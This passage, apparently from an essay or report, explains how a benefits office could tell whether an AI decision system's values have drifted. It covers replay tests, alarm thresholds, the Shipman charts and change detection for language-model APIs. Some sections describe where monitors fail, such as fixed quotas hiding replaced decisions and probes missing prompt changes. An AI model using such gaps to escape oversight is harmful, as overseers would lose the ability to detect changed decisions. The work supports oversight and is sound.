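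A sample of 24 papers is small, so Guo repeated the comparison on a larger random sample. The plan, registered beforehand, defined success as a fall of at least 25 percentage points in the accept share. On the 183 papers that both Opus versions reviewed, the accept share fell from 62 to 10 percent. Again no paper moved up, while 95 moved down. Between the two Gemini models, the accept share fell from 68 to 15 percent on 60 papers.

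Random variation between runs can't explain these shifts. When Guo reran the models on the main sample, one paper changed sides for each of the two Opus versions, five for Gemini 3.8 Flash and three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Guo also checked whether the gap depended on how the request was worded. The standard instructions reminded the model that most submissions fail and asked it not to inflate or deflate its scores, all in one sentence. One variation omitted that sentence, and another replaced it with a stated acceptance rate of 30 percent. A third replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions the software adds to every request, with a single line.

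| Instructions | Opus 4.6, accept side | Opus 5.5, accept side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% |
| No reminder about scores | 95% | 21% |
| Stated acceptance rate of 30% | 92% | 12% |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

The gap remained large throughout, and neither version came close to accepting about 30 percent, even when told to. But the shorter system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points with the model unchanged. For an office that monitors decisions, the instructions are part of the decision rule, so an update to the surrounding software can change the rule.

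The gap also depended on which papers Guo used. It was 68 points on the main sample, 52 on the random one and 44 on a further 57 papers. On 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither version claimed to recognize, it was 14. A replay therefore measures the change for the stored cases, so an office that wants to know how many live decisions have changed has to store a representative sample.

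Replaying public cases can measure a model's memory as well as its decision rule. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 11 of the papers from the previous year and accepted all 11, although its decisions on similar papers suggested it would accept about five.

Guo is the study's only author, and it is so far only a preprint, so it needs independent confirmation. The registered test makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for the main result. Guo has also registered tests of how well the models' ratings and rankings predict ICLR's decisions. ICLR announces its decisions on December 16, 2026, and Guo promises in the November 17 preprint to include the results in a later revision.

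### Critique, scorer and verdict

A reviewer reads a paper, writes a critique and chooses a rating, and a new version might differ at any of these stages. To separate the stages, Guo removed scores and recommendations from the critiques and had each Opus version rate both its own critiques and the other version's, without seeing the papers. On the 57 further papers, the shares of ratings on the accept side were as follows:

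| Author of the critique | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their full reviews of these papers, Opus 4.6 had accepted 58 percent and Opus 5.5 had accepted 14 percent, a fall of 44 points. Guo splits this fall into three terms:

- The critique term is the effect of switching to the newer version's critiques. The accept share falls by 25 points if Opus 4.6 does the rating and by 37 if Opus 5.5 does, for an average of −31.
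- The scorer term is the effect of having the newer version rate the same critique. The share rises by 19 points for Opus 4.6's critiques and by 7 for Opus 5.5's, for an average of +13.
- The verdict term covers the rest. Opus 4.6 was 33 points more generous in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone, and Opus 5.5 was only 7 points more generous. The difference is −26.

These add up to −44. On all 79 papers in both samples, the fall was 51 points, with terms of −35, +14 and −30.

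The critique term is the most robust of these results. It was also −35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, did the rating. It shrank to −24 when Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, so the tone of the newer critiques explains some of the effect but not most of it. The other terms depend more on the experiment's design. In a test on 22 papers where the scorer could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 was 14 points harsher than Opus 4.6 toward the same critiques, whereas it had been more lenient without the paper.

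After the rewriting, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample against the papers and judged that they supported 83 percent of Opus 5.5's points and 87 percent of Opus 4.6's. These results don't establish whether Opus 5.5 has different values or is simply better at reviewing.

The benefits office could use the same method if its system generates reasons before each decision. The office could store those reasons with each replayed decision to find out whether a new version uses different facts about claimants or weighs the same facts differently.

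### What a fixed quota hides

Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile rank among all submissions. The estimates of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 put the 57 further papers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical order), but the shares of these papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. On the main sample, Opus 5.5 gave papers lower percentiles than Opus 4.6 did and required a higher percentile for acceptance.

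A conference can normally accept only a limited number of papers. Guo calculated what would happen if each version accepted only the 30 percent it ranked highest, or 17 of 56 papers. The two versions would agree on about 46 of the papers, compared with 32 when each used its own ratings. Most of the drift would disappear from the decisions, and all of it would disappear from the number of acceptances, which would be the same by design.

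The versions would still agree on only about 12 of their 17 acceptances, so about five authors would lose their places to five others. By chance alone, the versions would agree on only about five acceptances, and some of the five replacements would probably occur even if the same version reviewed the papers twice. But a monitor that tracked the acceptance rate would not detect any of these replacements.

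A benefits office with money for exactly 1,200 grants a month would be in the same position. Its approval rate would stay at 60 percent as long as 2,000 people applied each month, however its system ranked them.

A quota also complicates the test of the decision given the case, because each decision depends on who else has applied. After the harvest, the system would approve 1,120 claims under its usual standard, but the quota would require 80 more. Approval rates would rise among steady claimants, irregular claimants, or both, and the test might indicate a new rule even though the system ranked people as before. The office can avoid this by recording each claim's score before the quota applies, and by testing and replaying those scores.

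### Other comparisons between versions

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on tasks such as deciding whether 19997 is prime. According to Kaplan, they found large changes on several tasks and also measured how often the same version's answer changed when they repeated a question, which was 2.8 percent of the time in one comparison and 7.0 percent in another. Kaplan points out that many later studies omit this check, which makes it hard to tell drift from noise.

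Later work has extended the comparisons to values. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across successive editions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* audited three generations from each of four families of open models, using five tests related to trustworthiness. The average change from one generation to the next was well above the audit's estimate of noise.

All these studies compare versions that the developer released as different models, so a careful office would at least know when to run a replay. A change is harder to anticipate when the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an August benchmark that had used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, such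 as pushing back or referring the user to help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. But only the opening prompts were identical, since another model improvised the user's side of each conversation. The word "latest" in the name also suggests that OpenAI might update the model.

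*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in answering moral questions halved over seven weeks, even though the model's identifier was supposed to refer to one fixed version. A related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The study could not determine what had changed on the provider's side. Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6 percent of the time after a few days. The same number of changed answers could therefore indicate drift in one model and ordinary noise in another.

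A sudden change in a replay can come from something other than the model. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o judge the answers of a second model that was adapting to GPT-4o's preferences. In May 2026, what the second model learned on one kind of task strongly affected how it handled another. In June, with the same procedure and the same model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs, and Liu concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated GPT-4o. But the effect returned on June 27, when Liu reached GPT-4o through a different intermediary. A fault in the earlier connection could explain the zeros as well as an update could. An office that gets a result like this should repeat the replay through another connection before concluding that the decision rule has changed.

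## Setting the sensitivity

Suppose the benefits office's approval rate falls from 60 to 54 percent, so the system refuses 120 more people a month. That fall is 3.8 standard errors, past the alarm threshold of 1.96 used earlier. A bank that measured the same fall with its industry's usual index would probably take no action.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble the ones whose records went into a scoring model. They sort applicants into categories and calculate

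PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers every category. For the benefits office there are two categories. The fall in approvals contributes −0.06 × ln(0.54 / 0.60) = 0.006 and the rise in refusals contributes 0.06 × ln(0.46 / 0.40) = 0.008, for a total of about 0.015 before rounding. The customary warning level is 0.1. The office would reach it only if approvals fell to about 44 percent, which is 320 more refusals a month. The next level, 0.25, corresponds to about 35 percent and 500 more refusals.

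*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these levels to Lewis, who named the index in 1994, though the formula is older and comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. In an example, Lewis treated a value below 0.10 as needing no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 as a sign that the bank might have to rebuild its model. He didn't derive the numbers from any particular size of shift or from the effects of chance. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. The convention varies too. Minitab's software documentation, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as severe.

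A fixed PSI threshold requires stronger evidence of change in a large office than in a small one. If nothing has changed, the number of cases multiplied by the PSI behaves like a chi-square statistic. With two categories and a long baseline, the square root of that product is roughly the number of standard errors between the current share and the baseline. A PSI of 0.1 is therefore about 14 standard errors in an office with 2,000 claims a month, and 2.2 in an office with 50.

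Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effect for borrowers in ten equal risk categories. With 50 borrowers and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24 percent of trials, which would have led the bank to rebuild a sound model. With 500 borrowers and a real shift equal to a PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 3 of 10,000 trials. The index was accurate in this second case, because 0.1 is less than 0.25, although Potgieter and colleagues count it as a failure too. Whether a bank should rebuild its model after a shift of that size depends on how much change it can tolerate.

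Thresholds set in standard errors have the opposite weakness, because they flag very small changes when there are many cases. In a national agency with two million claims a month, a fall in the approval rate from 60 to 59.9 percent would exceed a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A statistician might call that fall trivial, although it means 2,000 more refusals a month.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user first state the largest tolerable shift in any category, then test whether the real shift exceeds it. Suppose the benefits office has a long baseline and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the real shift is exactly at its limit. If it tolerates a fall of 3 points in its approval rate, or 60 more refusals a month, the alarm goes off below about 55.2 percent, so a month at 54 percent sets it off. If it tolerates 5 points, or 100 more refusals, the alarm goes off only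 below about 53.2 percent, so a month at 54 percent does not. The advantage is that an official has to state in writing how many more refusals are tolerable.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the office divides its claimants into 40 subgroups of 50 and tests each subgroup every month at the 5 percent level. Even if nothing has changed, it can expect two false alarms a month. With a threshold of three standard errors, each test has a 0.27 percent chance of a false alarm, and the office can expect about one every nine months.

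The average run length for a single subgroup is 20 months at the lower threshold and about 370 at the higher one. Watching 40 subgroups divides both figures by 40. The higher threshold also delays alarms for real drift. The table assumes a long baseline and a sudden fall in one subgroup's approval rate.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms, all subgroups | Average time to detect a 20-point fall | Average time to detect a 10-point fall |
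|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | Two weeks | 1.2 months | 3 months |
| 3 standard errors | 9 months | 2.2 months | 16 months |

If the approval rate falls by 10 points in a subgroup with 50 decisions a month, the system refuses five more people each month. At the higher threshold, it would refuse about 80 extra people before the alarm went off, compared with 15 at the lower one.

The lower threshold isn't obviously better, because someone has to investigate every alarm. In a month with a real 20-point fall in one subgroup, about 70 percent of the expected alarms would be false at a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and about 19 percent at three. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. It is often a more useful guide than the chance of any false alarm, which nobody can keep near zero across thousands of series without missing most real changes.

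England's healthcare regulator has faced this problem on a much larger scale. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe a system that looks for excess deaths in about 1,200 categories of patient at each of 160 hospital trusts, using up to 200,000 CUSUM charts at a time. They aimed to keep the false discovery rate below 10 percent. Recalculating the threshold for each batch of data would have been statistically better, but they found a changing threshold hard to justify to the public. The calculated thresholds were usually near a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the regulator fixed the threshold at that value.

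The system merged categories that had few patients and generated about 30 alerts a quarter, few enough for staff to examine each one. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator raised 42 with the hospitals. The rest presumably seemed to result from record-keeping or case mix.

Explaining alerts away can become a habit. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, set off alerts from mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. The regulator began investigating in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality and many organizational failures. An excuse like faulty coding is easier to believe when most earlier alerts have been false.

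### Small groups and large groups

Using the same threshold for every group protects some groups less than others. Suppose 50 of the office's 2,000 monthly claimants are refugees, and the system has been approving 60 percent of refugees and non-refugees alike. The office compares each month with one earlier month, using a threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| Group | Claims a month | Fall needed for an alarm | Extra refusals a month |
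|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 50 | 19 points | 10 |
| Everyone else | 1,950 | 3 points | 60 |

The system could refuse nearly a third of the refugees it used to approve before the office got an alarm. For other claimants, the alarm would come after it refused only about a twentieth. In absolute numbers, though, the monitor is more sensitive to refugees, the smaller group, because ten extra refusals are enough to trigger an alarm. This may seem reasonable to an official who wants to limit the total number of wrongful refusals, but it won't to a refugee who wants the same protection as other claimants.

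Hospital regulators display the same inequality in a funnel plot, which shows each hospital's result against its size, between limits that widen as hospitals get smaller. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plot year-to-year changes in bloodstream infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA. Of 168 hospital trusts, 16 were outside the 95 percent limits, compared with about 8 expected by chance alone. A small trust could have had a much larger proportional rise than a big one and still stayed within the limits.

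The office might try to protect both groups equally by raising an alarm whenever either group's rate moves by 5 points. Chance alone would then cause an alarm in about six of every ten months for the refugees, but only about once in 700 months for the others. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms about refugees.

Collecting more claims is a better remedy but slow. The office would need 39 months of refugees' claims both before and after a change to match one month of everyone else's. Replaying stored cases avoids most of this delay, because the office decides how many to store from each group. In the earlier replay example, 400 stored claims were enough to show a fall of less than 4 points. Collecting 400 claims from refugees would take eight months, but the office would only have to do it once. It would still have to know in advance that refugees' claims were worth storing.

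### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued about thresholds of this kind for decades. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgment. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, quoted in *The value judgments of scientific acceptance rules* (2018), restates it as a rule to believe a hypothesis only if its probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.99, that depends on the harm an error would do.

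For a monitor, the argument can be written as a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the decision rule has changed, M the harm of missing a real change, and F the harm of a false alarm. Raising the alarm does less expected harm than staying silent if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a change is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the office should act once the probability of a change passes 10 percent. If a false alarm is nineteen times as bad as missing a change, the office should wait until the probability reaches 95 percent. Statistics can help estimate the probability, but it doesn't determine how bad one error is relative to the other. An office that adopts a threshold of 1.96 because it is conventional has accepted some ratio between the two without examining it.

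The healthcare regulator had to decide how far a hospital trust could exceed its target for MRSA infections before the trust counted as underachieving. After "lengthy discussion," according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, it allowed one standard deviation. It allowed two for measures where it saw less scope for a trust to improve, or where the standard was just the national average. The regulator was therefore stricter where it thought hospitals could do more about the problem, so its thresholds reflected a judgment about responsibility as much as about chance.

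Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and should leave decisions to the people who have to act. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends this objection and a related one from Isaac Levi, who distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. Levi thought only decisions about what to do presuppose value judgments.

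Levi's distinction doesn't help the designer of an alarm, because raising an alarm is an action. It starts an investigation and takes staff away from other work.

Jeffrey's advice is easier to apply. The office could publish the figures for all 40 subgroups each month and raise no alarm. But whoever reads those 480 figures a year would have to decide which ones deserve attention. That person would also be applying a threshold, probably an unwritten one that shifts with their workload.

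The figures also wouldn't be the probabilities Jeffrey had in mind, because a distance in standard errors measures how surprising a month would be if nothing had changed. To turn it into the probability of a change, the office needs an estimate of how likely a change was beforehand. Suppose a subgroup of 50 passes the 1.96 threshold against a long baseline, and the only alternative to no change is a 20-point fall. The probability of that fall is now about 14 percent if the office had given it a 1 in 100 chance, and about 65 percent if it had given it a 1 in 10 chance. Officials who trust the system's vendor could start from the lower estimate and officials who don't from the higher one, and so interpret the same alarm differently.

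Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 by pointing out that researchers also risk harmful errors earlier in their work, when they choose a method or classify ambiguous evidence. The benefits office makes such choices when it defines its subgroups or decides whether a claim referred to a caseworker counts as a refusal, and these choices affect every probability it later reports.

Jeffrey's reply still suggests a useful division of labor. An alarm needs a threshold, but people who answer to the public can choose it after the monitor's designers work out how many false alarms and how much delay each option would bring, as in the table of 40 subgroups.

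### The Shipman charts

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The police caught him only because he forged a will badly. A public inquiry asked statisticians whether a monitor could have exposed him sooner, and their answers depended heavily on how they set it up.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a relative of the CUSUM chart to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. With reasonable thresholds, the alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. According to Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, a woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of 260 confirmed or probable victims, so about three-quarters of the deaths came after the earlier date. Spiegelhalter and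 Best stress that the 1985 alarm is theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors' patients.

For the second study, *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London assembled such data for 1,009 family doctors in five areas from 1993 to 1999. They drew a CUSUM chart for each doctor, with an allowance for differences between patients that the records didn't show. Charts designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations in the death rate flagged 33 doctors, and charts designed to detect a rise of four flagged 12. Both groups included Shipman. The last column shows how many other doctors would have come under suspicion at the same rates among the about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales.

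| Rise the chart was designed to detect | Doctors flagged, including Shipman | Other doctors flagged | Others nationally, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | 32 | About 860 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | 11 | About 290 |

According to written evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into baby deaths at an English hospital, the stricter chart would have signaled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman. He had been killing for more than 20 years by then.

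The 11 other doctors had an innocent explanation, as far as anyone could tell. Many of their patients lived in care homes, where death rates are high. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes the review of the five who practiced in West Sussex. Two experienced doctors independently read the files of 153 dead patients. They found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases neither was sure they would have signed the death certificate, mainly because the notes were too thin. Billett and colleagues called the review time-consuming and costly, and it covered only one year of each doctor's work.

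A threshold high enough to avoid flagging innocent doctors can also miss many killings. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that in the early 1990s Shipman's patients had about ten more deaths a year than expected, which was 1.7 standard deviations above normal. A monitor that checked each year separately against a threshold of 1.96 would have missed him in most of those years. By 1998, with nearly 40 excess deaths, he was 6.6 standard deviations above normal, and almost any threshold would have caught him. A running total is better at detecting a steady excess like this, but only after several years of deaths.

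Everyone involved agreed on the metric and on which direction was bad, but they still had to decide how many innocent doctors to investigate for each murderer caught. A benefits office has a less obvious target, but a false alarm about its software does less harm because it doesn't accuse a person of murder. The office can therefore set a lower threshold than a monitor of doctors, as long as it has the staff to follow up the alarms.

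### Tracking models through token probabilities

An office whose system runs on a commercial language model might want to know about every change to the model, however small. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with the one-letter prompt "x."

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some providers share the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers request a one-token reply to "x" and record those values. Identical requests give slightly different values, partly because the provider's computers process many users' requests together, so the researchers average the values over a batch of requests, do the same for a later batch, and measure the average difference between the two sets of averages.

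A test of the method used 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which one training example slightly changes the model's internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at telling altered models from originals, compared with 0.88 for repeatedly asking the models 100 algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $332 a year with the algebra questions and 14 cents a year with the prompt "x".

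The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies make models available to other software. They sent each one a request every hour for more than four months, collected 1.7 million responses, and identified 37 suspected changes.

That count depends on a threshold they chose by hand. Since they didn't know when the models had changed, they reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. With so many checks, a threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 2,300 false alarms even if the differences had followed a bell curve. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to share details.

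None of the 37 alarms shows what a model had come to favor, and the method can't distinguish retraining from new hardware. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because even new hardware can affect whether others can reproduce a result. That is a good reason for a researcher to want such an alarm, but an office looking for value drift would have to replay real claims after each one.

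The method can also miss important changes. If the office rewrote the instructions that its own software adds to each claim, the decisions on those claims could change. In Guo's experiment with paper reviews, shorter instructions lowered one model's acceptances by 25 points. But the provider's model would be the same, so its reply to "x" would not change.

A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for providers that don't share probabilities. The researchers search for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. With the model's randomness set as low as possible, a tiny change to the model can switch which of the two it produces, while a prompt with one much likelier token keeps producing the same one. They found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tried, and the method costs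 about a thirtieth as much as the next-best one that uses only the model's replies.

The benefits office could use this idea by replaying claims that its system only just approves or refuses. These would reveal a small change in the rule sooner than ordinary claims would. But if a fifth of them changed from approval to refusal, the office couldn't conclude that a fifth of its claimants were now worse off, because it had picked the claims most likely to change.

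## Deciding whether an alarm marks a change of values

An alarm means only that the benefits office's decisions differ from the baseline by more than chance would usually explain, so someone still has to find out why. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that software now does much of the detection, but investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

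Suppose the alarm follows a fall in the approval rate from 60 to 54 percent. The case mix hasn't changed, and the system now refuses 920 claims a month instead of 800.

### From the alarm to a judgment

The office should start by looking for faults in the data. Naveed and colleagues warn that an error in the software that collects and converts data can pass unnoticed into a model that is working properly. For example, a redesigned form might leave the employment field blank, so that the system treats people with steady jobs as if they had never worked. The office can check for such errors by comparing a sample of the files the system received with what the claimants sent. These faults harm claimants and need urgent repair, but fixing them doesn't require a debate about values.

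Next, the office should repeat the measurement on new claims. After a second alarm the following month, the officials in the earlier example who trusted the vendor would raise their probability of a real fall from 14 to 73 percent, and those who didn't would raise theirs from 65 to 97 percent. Both groups would then mostly agree that something had changed. Repetition rules out only chance, though, because a broken form could set off the alarm every month.

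The third step is to find which decisions changed. If the office replays 400 stored claims through the old and new versions of the system, it should see about 24 more refusals. It can then check what those claims have in common, such as a long job gap or a scanned payslip. Almost any 24 claims will have something in common, so the office should test the pattern on other claims before believing it.

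The office then describes the change in words. It should first write down how the decisions changed, for example "The system refuses more people with job gaps over six months," because people can check that statement against the claims. It can then try to name what the system favors or disfavors, for example "The system has become less forgiving of unstable work." This is the first step that requires anyone to name a value, although the earlier choices of record, baseline and threshold limited which values could come up.

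Finally, the office gives the description to people with the authority to decide whether the change is acceptable. In a benefits office, these are the officials who answer for the program, with advice from lawyers and from someone who represents claimants. The vendor and the monitoring team can explain what changed but have no special standing to make that decision. Naveed and colleagues also stress that monitoring works only if an organization assigns these responsibilities clearly and can act on what it finds.

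### Describing a difference in words

A language model can help with the description. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' answers to the same requests. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge each pair on each scale. A pair scores 1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no difference or if a judge's verdict depends on which answer it saw first. The average over all pairs shows how consistently the scale separates the two models.

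The software discards a scale if the judges agree too little or if the average is below 0.05. It then searches for new scales in the pairs that the existing scales don't distinguish. An office would need a stricter limit than 0.05 because, with 400 pairs and no ties, chance alone would produce an average at least 0.05 from zero about a third of the time.

The resulting scales were much better at telling models apart than at finding the differences that mattered to people. In real users' conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the scales identified which model had written an answer 80 percent of the time. They predicted which answer the user preferred only 61 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

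Dunlap and colleagues also compared its output with the observations of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The software found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formality and its disclaimers. It missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it keeps strictly to the question while humans digress. The researchers think this is probably because GPT-4o proposed the scales and these are weaknesses of GPT models. An office that asks a model to describe a change in a closely related model could have the same problem.

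Dunlap and colleagues call a difference between models useful if judges can agree on it, it separates the models and it predicts what users prefer. Without the last requirement, they point out, a model's frequent use of the letter "e" could count. But an office that kept that requirement would tend to find differences that its users already have opinions on. For value drift, it makes more sense to drop the requirement and let officials discard the trivial differences.

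### The same decisions from different goals

Even an accurate description may leave open whether the system's values have changed. The 120 additional refusals have at least three possible explanations:

- The system has become better at spotting fraud.
- It has become worse at reading documents, so it overlooks proof that people are entitled.
- It gives more weight to cost.

Only the last of these is a change in what the system favors, yet all three could produce the same monthly figures. More figures might not help, as a smaller example shows. The system originally approved 70 percent of claimants with steady work records and 50 percent of those with irregular ones. If it starts misreading one in ten work records in each group, the rates become 68 and 52 percent. If it reads every record correctly but gives work history four-fifths as much weight as before, the rates are also 68 and 52 percent.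 An office that records only the true work history and the decision could not tell which had happened, however many claims it reviewed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They consider software that observes a person and tries to infer what the person wants. They split the person into a reward function R, which states how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. A pair fits the observed behavior π if

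p(R) = π.

Any behavior is compatible with any reward function under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior. More observation would not help identify the reward function, since this holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The office can therefore always attribute the new decisions to a change in the planner's competence and assume the goal stayed the same. It can often also attribute them to a change of goal, provided the old planner could produce those decisions.

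Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of what the person wants and how they choose actions, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They identify three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and merely behaves as they do. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing and is perfectly rational. In the third, the person wants the reverse and chooses the worst action every time. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to it, so they are among the simplest.

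Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and hardly lengthens the program. A system that tries to pay eligible people and usually succeeds is therefore about as simple as one that tries not to pay them and usually fails.

These results depend on the programming language, but they hold in any language that can express the reversals briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail it takes to specify human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

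They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, and people at the benefits office will too. Hardly anyone would suggest that its system is trying to starve claimants but failing. But the fraud, document and cost explanations are all sensible, so the office can't use general assumptions about sensible behavior to choose between them.

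### Reading priorities from a series of decisions

Some researchers infer priorities from decisions by assuming that the decision-maker plans in a particular way. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) studies who received donated livers in the United States between 1995 and 2020. A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with known features and learns from the results. The inverse problem is to infer from the choices how much weight the decision-maker gave each feature at each time.

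For every liver, the data show which patients were waiting and who received it. The model scores each patient a on eight features x, such as age, a weight difference and various blood tests, using a set of weights w that can change over time. The probability that patient a gets the liver is

P(a) = exp(α w · x_a) / Σ exp(α w · x_b),

where the sum covers every waiting patient b, and α determines how closely the choices follow the scores. If α is high, the top-scoring patient nearly always gets the liver. If it is zero, the choice is random.

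In 2000, the model gave little weight to creatinine, which indicates kidney function, and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Both became much more important after 2002, when MELD, a scoring system that weights them most heavily, came into use. Their importance declined toward the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Bilirubin, another component of MELD, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues gave the software no information about policy changes, so the match with the events of 2002 and 2015 is good evidence that the method can recover real changes in how people made decisions.

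They also tested it on simulated decision-makers whose weights they knew. On one whose weights changed suddenly, the more flexible of their two methods had an average error of 0.15. Assuming all features always mattered equally gave an error of 0.24, and a standard method that assumes the weights never change did slightly worse than that.

The method resolves much of the ambiguity between goals and competence by assumption. In the liver analysis, it assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features, that choices follow the score with a constant amount of randomness, and that the weights usually change smoothly. Only the product of α (how closely choices follow the score) and w (the weights) affects the choices, so a decision-maker who became more careless would look exactly like one whose weights had all shrunk proportionally. Hüyük and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting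 the relative importance of the features, which stays the same in both cases. But if a benefits system began misreading only payslips, income would seem to have become less important in its decisions.

An alarm can also result from information missing from the record. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the decline in the late 2000s to the growing use of exceptions, which gave priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that blood tests don't fully reflect. The eight features did not include those exceptions, so their growing use made it look as if blood tests were being given less weight.

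The method treats the weights as beliefs about which transplants will do well, so it presents every change as learning. A doctor who came to care more about younger patients would look the same as one who learned that younger patients benefit more. Hüyük and colleagues don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions, and they offer the weights as a starting point for investigation. The benefits office could use them that way after an alarm.

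### Evidence beyond the decisions

The office can test the three explanations for the additional refusals by changing one thing about a claim at a time and running the claim again. It should also have caseworkers investigate some of the newly refused claims. The explanations predict different results for these checks.

| Test | Better at spotting fraud | Worse at reading documents | More weight on cost |
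|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers investigate the newly refused claims | Mostly fraudulent | Mostly genuine | Mostly genuine |
| Typed copies replace the scanned documents | Still refused | Mostly approved | Still refused |
| The same claim asks for less money | Still refused | Still refused | More often approved |

No single row is enough to decide whether the system's values changed. If fraud is more common among large claims, a system that has become better at spotting fraud might also decide more leniently when the amount is lower. To rule that out, the office would need the caseworkers' findings, which are information about outcomes that the monitor never had.

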